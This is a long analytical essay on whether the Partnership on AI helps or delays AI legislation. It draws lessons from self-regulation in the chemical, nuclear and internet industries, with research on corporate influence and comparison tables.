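In September 2019 the Partnership's *Visa Laws, Policies, and Practices* recommended that governments process visas for AI researchers faster and create a visa category for them. Visa refusals had kept many African researchers away from a major AI conference in Montreal the year before. The proposal would have helped these researchers, and it would also have helped the founding companies recruit. It shows that the Partnership was willing to ask governments to change policy, but it is a poor test of the Partnership's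 independence from the companies, because they had no reason to object.

The Partnership also advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2019 it commented on NIST's plans for AI standards, and in 2021 it wrote to NIST again while the agency was preparing its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST published the framework in January 2023. Like the Partnership's own recommendations, the framework is voluntary.

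NIST has cited the Partnership's work at least once. Its 2024 supplement to the framework, which covers generative AI, cites a glossary in which the Partnership explained terms for marking synthetic media. A shared vocabulary is useful because a rule on watermarks will not work well if companies and officials use the word for different things, but one cited glossary is a small contribution to a voluntary document. The supplement also cites the AI Incident Database, which had left the Partnership by then.

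### The UN Global Dialogue

On 1 July 2026 Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, wrote that she was co-leading the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva the following week. The Dialogue is the counterpart of a scientific panel of 40 researchers that all 193 UN member states set up by resolution. The panel collects evidence, and the Dialogue is supposed to use that evidence to guide policymakers.

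Finlay wanted the meeting to do three things:

- connect research efforts that had been working separately, such as the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and a planned report from the Global South;
- strengthen the institutes that already evaluate AI, and link their international network with the UN panel;
- commit to building what researchers need to do science in the open.

All of these could help a government that later wanted to regulate, but none is binding on companies. Finlay thought one measure of the meeting's success was whether it produced a shared commitment to "rigorous, inclusive scientific consensus-building".

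Some researchers would be wary of this emphasis on putting science first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries have used in earlier policy debates to put off regulation until long after it was needed. Companies that AI laws would affect also produce much of the research on AI, so if officials wait for evidence before acting, these companies can influence how long they wait.

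Finlay complained that governments already had to make important decisions without verified measurements, which is an argument for better evidence at any stage. She did not ask governments to wait, but a company that wanted to postpone a law could quote the same passage.

### Ochigame's argument about mild regulation

Ochigame's article in The Intercept has the best-known version of the argument that work like the Partnership's hinders regulation. Ochigame distinguished three things a government can do about a controversial technology, and used facial recognition as the example:

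| Option | What it means for facial recognition | What a large seller loses |
|---|---|---|
| No legal regulation | Companies publish principles and follow them if they wish | Nothing |
| Mild regulation | A law requires tests for bias | The cost of the tests |
| Restrictive regulation | A city bans the technology | Its customers in that city |

Companies oppose the restrictive option, but a big company may even prefer mild regulation to none, because its smaller rivals are less able to afford the cost of complying.

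Companies also fund research on AI ethics. Much of that research is about how to make a system fairer or more transparent, and it leads to adjustments that a company can make voluntarily or that a mild law can require. A company that sells a system has less reason to fund research on whether anyone should sell it at all. Legislators who consult the experts therefore hear much more about adjustments than about bans. Companies can produce this result by influencing which questions get funded, without bribing anyone or dictating conclusions.

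This argument is strong partly because it holds even if everyone is sincere. Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of an influential 2012 paper on fairness in algorithms, told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because the company was developing a new advertising system, and a service "free of regulatory problems" would be good for business. Ochigame believed Dwork's intentions were honest.

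The Partnership's promise not to lobby is not very reassuring, because American law treats only some ways of influencing legislation as lobbying. The tax rules for charities, for example, exempt nonpartisan research. Ochigame accepted that the Partnership might not have to register as a lobbyist, but pointed out that its staff had hoped to influence S.B. 10, California's bail law.

Eight months before Ochigame, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar argument. He accused technology companies of funding ethics research to create the illusion of action and delay real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

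The argument's main weakness is that "mild" covers almost everything short of a ban. A law requiring one bias test is mild, but a law with inspections and large fines might be too, as long as the company can still sell its product. If the Partnership recommended the inspections, Ochigame could still count this as support for the companies' position. The Partnership's record is also mixed, since its silence on facial recognition fits the argument better than its report on pretrial tools does.

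### Research on corporate influence

Two studies of corporate influence on AI policy help show how common these tactics are, but neither names the Partnership in its main text.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. They were looking for regulatory capture, which they defined as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Influence alone is not enough, since a company may persuade a government to do something sensible. They listed 15 ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. The most common answers were:

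- **Agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews):** companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others.
- **Advocacy (13):** companies and trade associations talk to officials directly, for example at private meetings.
- **Academic capture (10):** companies influence researchers, who then influence officials.
- **Information management (9):** companies choose what to reveal about their systems.

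Agenda-setting and academic capture resemble what Ochigame described. Some interviewees also worried that voluntary commitments set the agenda for later laws, because officials start from what companies already do. One thought large companies might want a law that copied their existing practices, because they would have to spend little more while competitors had to catch up. But only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and most interviewees were more concerned about weak rules or a lack of rules.

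Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warned against drawing that conclusion from their results. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers asked about harmful influence in the United States, so the results can't show how often industry advice improves a law.

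For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news coverage instead of interviews. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind was breaking or evading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

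Two of the 27 mechanisms could apply to the Partnership. The first is "standard setting in consortia", in which a group of companies dictates practices without involving the other people affected. This describes the Frontier Model Forum, which has no civil society members, better than the Partnership, which has many and can't dictate anything. The second is ethics washing, and whether that charge is fair depends on how widely the Partnership's guidance is adopted.

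The article counts are a rough guide at best. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles they agreed on none. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion. The counts also depend heavily on which articles were chosen, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to show that any of the mechanisms changed a law.

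They also recorded arguments against regulation. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Praise for self-regulation was much less common. This could mean that by 2023 companies preferred to oppose rules openly and had less need for the gentler approach that Ochigame described in 2019. But journalists are more likely to report a public attack on a law than a working group that slowly changes what officials consider reasonable.

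### The case for preparing the ground

The opposing argument is that the Partnership can help legislatures avoid writing well-intentioned but bad laws. In a minor example, San Francisco's ban on facial recognition accidentally covered city employees' iPhones. A requirement that AI systems be "safe" or "fair" is a bigger problem, because a court can't apply it until someone has decided what to measure. Before a bill exists, the Partnership can bring together people who know how the systems work and people who know whom they harm, so that a legislature has definitions and tests to choose from when it is ready to act.

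Wei and colleagues partly agree. They consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise. One interviewee described a congressional hearing at which former officials, speaking for a cryptocurrency exchange, gave legislators useful information about preventing cybercrime, mixed with claims that suited the company.

But the same interviews suggest that technical advice can weaken a law as well as improve it. One expert thought that congressional offices with more technical staff were less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Another said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else, so their opponents can hardly win. People debating how to measure bias in a face-matching system, for example, may produce a better test without discussing whether the police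 should have the system.

Wei and colleagues agreed with Lyons that governments lack expertise, but they put more emphasis on building it inside the state, for instance by fully funding NIST. They also wanted people outside industry to have better access to policymaking, especially before laws are drafted. The Partnership could provide some of that access, since its nonprofit members can speak to officials at this stage. However, the companies may then be heard twice, through the Partnership and through their own representatives.

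### What would distinguish delay from preparation

The best evidence that the Partnership delayed legislation would be a case where a company told legislators they didn't need a bill because the company was a member, and the legislators then dropped the bill. Internal emails showing that a company joined to delay legislation would also be strong evidence. Ochigame's emails don't show that a company used the Partnership to stop a law.

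Evidence of preparation would include a statute that adopted one of the Partnership's definitions, or a legislative report that credited it with a provision. The NIST reference is a modest example. It would be stronger evidence if the Partnership publicly supported a binding law that its founders opposed, because Ochigame's argument implies that this will not happen.

Comparing subjects the Partnership worked on with subjects it avoided may also help show whether its work delayed laws. If it did, laws should have come more slowly where the Partnership published detailed recommendations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both kinds of subject. It requires companies that generate synthetic media to mark it in a way that software can detect, a subject on which the Partnership had written a framework. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and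 bans companies from building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The Partnership had taken no position on facial recognition.

Both sets of rules arrived in the same law, so there is no sign that the Partnership's work slowed one of them down, and little sign that it sped one up. The European Commission had already proposed disclosure rules for deepfakes in 2021, two years before the Partnership published its framework. A comparison of only two subjects can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

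One would also expect a small effect given the money involved. The Partnership spent $8.4 million on all its work in 2024, while Birhane and colleagues describe a campaign by technology investors and executives who pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Companies that want to stop a law also have more direct methods than working through a nonprofit with half its directors from outside industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

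On this evidence, the Partnership probably helped a little with preparation, but the charge that it delayed legislation remains unproven. The interviews better support Ochigame's broader claim that company money steers research away from bans, which could be true even if the Partnership itself had little influence.

### What the EU and Illinois can do

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models that the Partnership has never had. The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, and order the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

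The EU's rules have gaps as well. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply. The Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the market, and its preamble excludes some models used only internally. It is therefore uncertain how far the rules would have covered the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Companies can influence a binding law too. Providers of general-purpose models can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues write that industry helped draft the code, and that successive drafts became weaker until the protections for human rights were optional. If that is right, the companies weakened part of a law, as Ito accused the Partnership of weakening the Media Lab's advice on bail.

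Illinois will require annual audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither the Partnership's synthetic media framework nor the White House accord imposes such a legal duty. But the audits will not start until 2028, and a developer can train and release several models between audits. The federal government may also try to block the law, since President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at preventing states from regulating AI.

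## What other industries show about self-regulation

A company that sells AI in the European Union has a reason to follow the AI Act because the Commission can fine it. Voluntary programmes have to offer some other reason, and many do. By 2010, about 250,000 sites in 155 countries had joined ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that goes beyond legal requirements. Research on such programmes, mostly in older industries, gives some idea of when members keep their promises.

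### Why a company would obey a rule it could ignore

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats voluntary programmes as clubs. In economics, a club offers something that many people can enjoy at once but that it can withhold from outsiders, such as a golf course. A voluntary programme offers its members a reputation. When a factory cuts its pollution, everyone nearby gets cleaner air, whether or not they paid for it. But only members can use the programme's name, and customers, investors or regulators who care about pollution may treat them better.

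A company could cut its pollution and announce it without joining a programme, but outsiders would have trouble checking the claim, and the company could quietly change its mind. A programme's rules are harder to change, so membership is more believable than a company's own promise.

A programme's name helps its members' reputations only if membership is evidence of good conduct. If a programme has no entry requirements, the worst companies have the most to gain from joining, since they need the reputation most. If nobody checks on members afterwards, a company can adopt the rules on paper and avoid the expense of following them. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both as threats to self-regulation. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, publication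 of the results, and penalties as remedies.

Strict rules make a scheme's name more valuable but put companies off joining. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes the same tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The Partnership avoids this trade-off because members don't have to follow its recommendations. Membership therefore gives customers little reason to trust a partner more than another company, though customers who don't know this may do so anyway. Ralf Herbrich of Amazon said at the launch that the Partnership would improve customer trust, so at least one founder expected some reputational benefit.

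### What compliance costs and what cheating pays

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that setting up the management system for ISO 14001 and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site.

Suppose that following a programme's rules costs such a company $600,000 a year, and that membership brings it $800,000 a year in extra business. These figures are invented. If the company joins and complies, it gains $200,000. If it joins and ignores the rules, its gain depends on the checks:

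| Checks on members | Gain from complying | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 25% chance of detection; cheats lose the extra business | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 25% chance of detection; cheats lose the extra business and pay $2 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% chance of detection; cheats lose the extra business | $200,000 | $160,000 |

Compliance pays better when it costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by everything a cheat would lose. In the third row, a cheat has a one-in-four chance of losing $2.8 million. That is an expected loss of $700,000, which is more than the $600,000 cost of complying. A programme can therefore make up for rare inspections with large penalties, or for small penalties with frequent inspections, but it can't have both rare inspections and small penalties.

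Reputation also depends on what the other members do. If customers learn that many members cheat, the extra business might fall to $500,000. An honest member would then lose $100,000 a year and have a reason to leave. Without checks, a member that cheated would still gain $500,000 and stay.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Some follow a rule because their engineers believe in it or because it saves money. Others break it because they lack the staff or knowledge to comply, which Potoski and Prakash think is a particular problem for small firms. Training might help a company that doesn't know how to comply, but a fine does little.

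The Partnership is in the first row of the table. By this reasoning, we can expect companies to adopt its recommendations mainly when doing so takes little money or effort, or when they have other reasons to do the same thing.

### The threat of a law

The threat of legislation can make companies willing to regulate themselves. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) found this effect in voluntary environmental agreements by European industry. The "hierarchy" is the state, which can impose rules if companies fail to agree on their own.

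The company in the example might face a law that would cost it $3 million a year. If the industry has only three companies, cheating by one of them might raise the chance of the law by 25 percentage points, an expected cost of $750,000. Cheating would then bring in only $50,000 even without inspections, and the company would do better to comply. In an industry of 200 companies, cheating by one company might raise the chance by only one point, an expected cost of $30,000, so cheating would pay again. A threat to the whole industry gives every company a reason to want a programme, but it deters individual members from cheating only if there are few of them or someone is checking.

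Andrew King, who studied the chemical industry's programme with Michael Lenox, later drew a similar conclusion in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He wrote that the more effective programmes rely on pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that they also need clear and impartial evaluation of members.

Threats to legislate do not always work, however. Niclas Meyer examined the European intermodal transport industry, which moves goods in containers that pass between ships, trains and lorries. The companies found the European Commission's threat very credible, and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the private negotiations, but self-regulation still did not produce the result the theory predicts.

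When the Partnership began in 2016, the threat of regulation was much vaguer. The founders reportedly worried that regulators might step in, but the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021. Such a general worry may be enough to make companies set up a forum, but it gives them little reason to accept inspections.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries like this one, which citizens and governments see as unsafe or untrustworthy.

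The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for emissions. Members had to commit to "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but could decide how much to reduce. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

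King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation could work without penalties. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, so figures were available for both members and non-members from before and after the programme began.

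King and Lenox weighted each chemical in these figures by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated how much a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit. They classed a facility as dirty if it emitted more than this and clean if it emitted less.

The companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members, based partly on a survey in which King and Lenox asked business students which names they recognised. Members also polluted more than similar companies. This fits the theory of adverse selection, though famous companies also had a more honourable reason to join, since a scandal anywhere in the industry would hurt them most.

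Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler analysis. In a stricter one, which compared each company with itself over time, membership was again associated with slower improvement, but the result could have been due to chance. The stricter estimate depended entirely on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other companies.

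King and Lenox compared the years before and after 1990 to check whether Responsible Care had helped the whole industry, for instance by spreading good practice to suppliers and customers. The yearly rate of decline in emissions increased by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. This may be because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

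The study has some weaknesses. Its statistical models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox measured only emissions, but the code also covered other subjects, such as preparing for accidents. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, so members were improving too.

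Responsible Care relied on many of the same things as the Partnership, including regular meetings, shared advice, and the hope that companies would absorb new values or feel embarrassed in front of their peers. The association held thousands of meetings a year. Lyons expected similar influences to lead companies to follow the Partnership's recommendations.

The chemical industry later added checks. In 2002 its representative replied in the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that the industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme verified by outsiders. A trade-press article by Nick Basta later described mandatory compliance and auditing as part of the programme. King wrote that, according to a federal report, the research with Lenox had contributed directly to the improvement.

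ISO 14001, a newer programme with outside audits, did better in a similar test. Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study of about 3,700 American facilities found that certified facilities spent less time in breach of air-pollution law than they would have without certification. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski also found that joining reduced facilities' toxic emissions. They suspect that the audits made the difference, but they have no direct evidence for this, and the two programmes differ in other ways.

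All three studies needed figures from a regulator. King and Lenox pointed out that such research would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them. No law requires developers to report harms from their models in a form that would let a researcher compare partners with non-partners over ten years. The Partnership's planned Progress Hub will collect accounts that organisations write about themselves, which are closer to the chemical companies' self-assessments than to the public data that exposed those companies.

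### Nuclear power: inspectors from the industry and a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations the same year. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first detailed account of what followed and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the fact that a serious accident at one company's plant could ruin the prospects of all the others.

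The institute inspects every plant with teams that include experienced people from other plants, who know where to look for problems. In 1991 the GAO, the investigative office of Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* that the institute evaluated each plant about every 17 months, against standards higher than the legal minimum. The institute had no legal authority to make anyone act on the results.

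The institute had several other ways of applying pressure. In a presentation, James Ellis, a former head of the institute, listed numerical grades, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates among them. A poor grade can therefore cost a plant money as well as embarrass its chief executive in front of peers. Jack Devanney, an outspoken blogger on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. American law also makes the operators share the cost of a very large accident, so each has a financial interest in how the others run their plants.

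The industry also answers to a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants, inspects them itself and can fine their owners. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the agency, which ordered a shutdown on one of those occasions. They cite Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry was small and that regulation had reduced competition, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival.

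A nuclear operator is almost certain to face inspections and stands to lose a great deal if it fails one. But the evidence that the institute succeeded comes largely from one detailed history of the industry. Unlike in chemicals, there were no similar American plants outside the institute to compare with its members, so it is hard to separate the institute's effect from that of tougher regulation after the accident.

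The institute has also failed at times. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, pointed out that the institute's standards are higher than the regulator's, so a plant that breaks the regulator's rules must already have fallen below the institute's standards. Successful enforcement by the institute would have stopped the decline earlier. Lochbaum also cited long shutdowns at other plants as examples of this failure.

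Confidentiality can also keep safety information from the public. Ellis counts it among the reasons the institute works, presumably because staff speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. But the GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the regulator had decided not to issue a public safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry in private. The GAO found no evidence that the regulator was using the institute's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the regulator had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because the institute was doing something similar.

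The economists Wolak and Taylor looked to the institute for lessons for banking and warned that some of its methods would not transfer. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

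In AI, the Frontier Model Forum resembles the institute more than the Partnership does, since it is a small group of companies with similar products. But its members compete fiercely, and no American agency licenses their models.

### Internet companies: the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative is the body most similar to the Partnership, whose founders reportedly saw it as a precedent. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after American internet companies drew severe criticism for helping the Chinese government censor or identify their users. Its members agree on how a company should respond when a government demands personal data or the removal of content. For example, a company should interpret such demands narrowly and challenge those that seem unlawful.

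Unlike the Partnership, the initiative checks whether companies do this. An independent assessor examines a company's procedures and a selection of real cases, and reports to the initiative's board, which also includes non-company members. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and improving over time. In January 2014 it announced that all three founding companies had passed their first full assessments.

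"Good faith" is a generous standard, because a company can pass even if it sometimes hands over data it should have protected. The assessors also depend on the company for access to the cases, and they may not see cases the company is legally required to keep secret.

The EFF resigned over this last problem in October 2013. Edward Snowden's disclosures that summer had shown how extensively the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. Secrecy orders could prevent those companies from telling the initiative's other members what they had been forced to do. The EFF concluded that it could no longer endorse joint statements about the companies. It blamed the government for the secrecy and did not accuse the companies of breaking the initiative's rules.

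The EFF left because an existing check could not cover the most important cases, whereas Access Now, which resigned from the Partnership seven years later, left an organisation that had no such check. The EFF's departure also complicates the argument that self-regulation works best when a state backs it, because here the state was one of the bodies whose conduct the companies were supposed to resist.

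In 2020 the nonprofit MSI Integrity reviewed 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, drew on about a decade of research and concluded that these initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse. The initiatives rarely gave the people affected a real part in running them, and had inadequate methods for detecting abuses. MSI Integrity did see some value in them as places to learn and build trust.

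A lack of evidence that these initiatives had effects is not evidence that they had none. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* also cannot show what the companies would have done without them, whereas King and Lenox had non-members for comparison. The review is therefore better evidence about how these bodies are designed than about how much they achieve. Its criticism of their design still applies to the Partnership, which has less monitoring than many of the 40 initiatives reviewed.

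### The four bodies side by side

The table below rates each body on six features that the research suggests are important. The ratings are rough, and those for Responsible Care describe the programme of the 1990s, before it added audits.

| | Partnership on AI | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute | Global Network Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry conditions** | Weak: board approval, and dues for companies | Weak: a promise to adopt the code | Strong: members need a state licence to run a plant | Medium: a commitment to the principles and to assessment |
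| **Specific duties** | None: recommendations are optional | Medium: over 100 practices, no emissions targets | Strong: standards above the legal minimum | Medium: rules for handling government demands |
| **Monitoring** | None | Weak: companies assess themselves | Strong: regular inspection of every plant | Medium: independent assessors, with limited access to secret cases |
| **Sanctions** | None for ignoring a recommendation | Weak: expulsion, in theory | Strong: grades, insurance costs, a report to the regulator | Weak: mainly loss of membership |
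| **Public reporting** | Medium: case studies that companies choose | Weak: self-assessments go to the association | None: evaluations are confidential | Medium: summaries of the assessments |
| **State backing** | None | Weak: emissions data required by law, but no enforcement of the code | Strong: licences, inspections and fines | None |

The nuclear institute has the best record of the four but the worst rating for public reporting. Public reporting is probably not essential if inspectors, insurers and a regulator with real powers can see the results. Where nobody has such powers, it is one of the few ways to put pressure on a company, so the Partnership needs public reporting more than the institute does.

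Half of the directors on the Partnership's board come from nonprofits, while the chemical association's board consisted of industry executives. A more balanced board can produce better recommendations, but it doesn't give companies a reason to follow them.

### Is it fair to compare a forum with a regulator?

A defender of the Partnership could say that the table's criteria cover things it never tried to do. On this view, the Partnership is a forum where people who disagree can meet and write advice, and it should not be criticised for failing to inspect its participants any more than an academic conference would be.

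An inspection system like the nuclear industry's would make little sense for the Partnership's whole membership. Nuclear operators run similar plants under licence, while the Partnership's members range from Microsoft to small charities and have no common activity to inspect.

Unlike Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, the Partnership has no code for its members, so it can't be accused of failing to enforce one. But a forum has to influence companies through discussion, shared knowledge and embarrassment, and in the chemical industry these did not make members improve faster than non-members. The result might be different in AI, where good practice is less settled and companies have more to learn from each other. Showing this would require examples of companies that learned something and changed what they did.

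The comparison with the Global Network Initiative is the strongest. Like the Partnership, the Initiative is a forum with companies, rights groups and academics on its board, and it depends on its members' consent. It still agreed on specific duties and sent in assessors, partly because it chose a narrow subject. The Partnership could have done the same for a single recommendation, such as its framework on synthetic media, without inspecting all its members on everything.

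Google and Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008, and Facebook joined it in 2013. All three had therefore already agreed to let outsiders assess how they handled government demands when they helped launch the Partnership in 2016, but the Partnership required no similar assessment.
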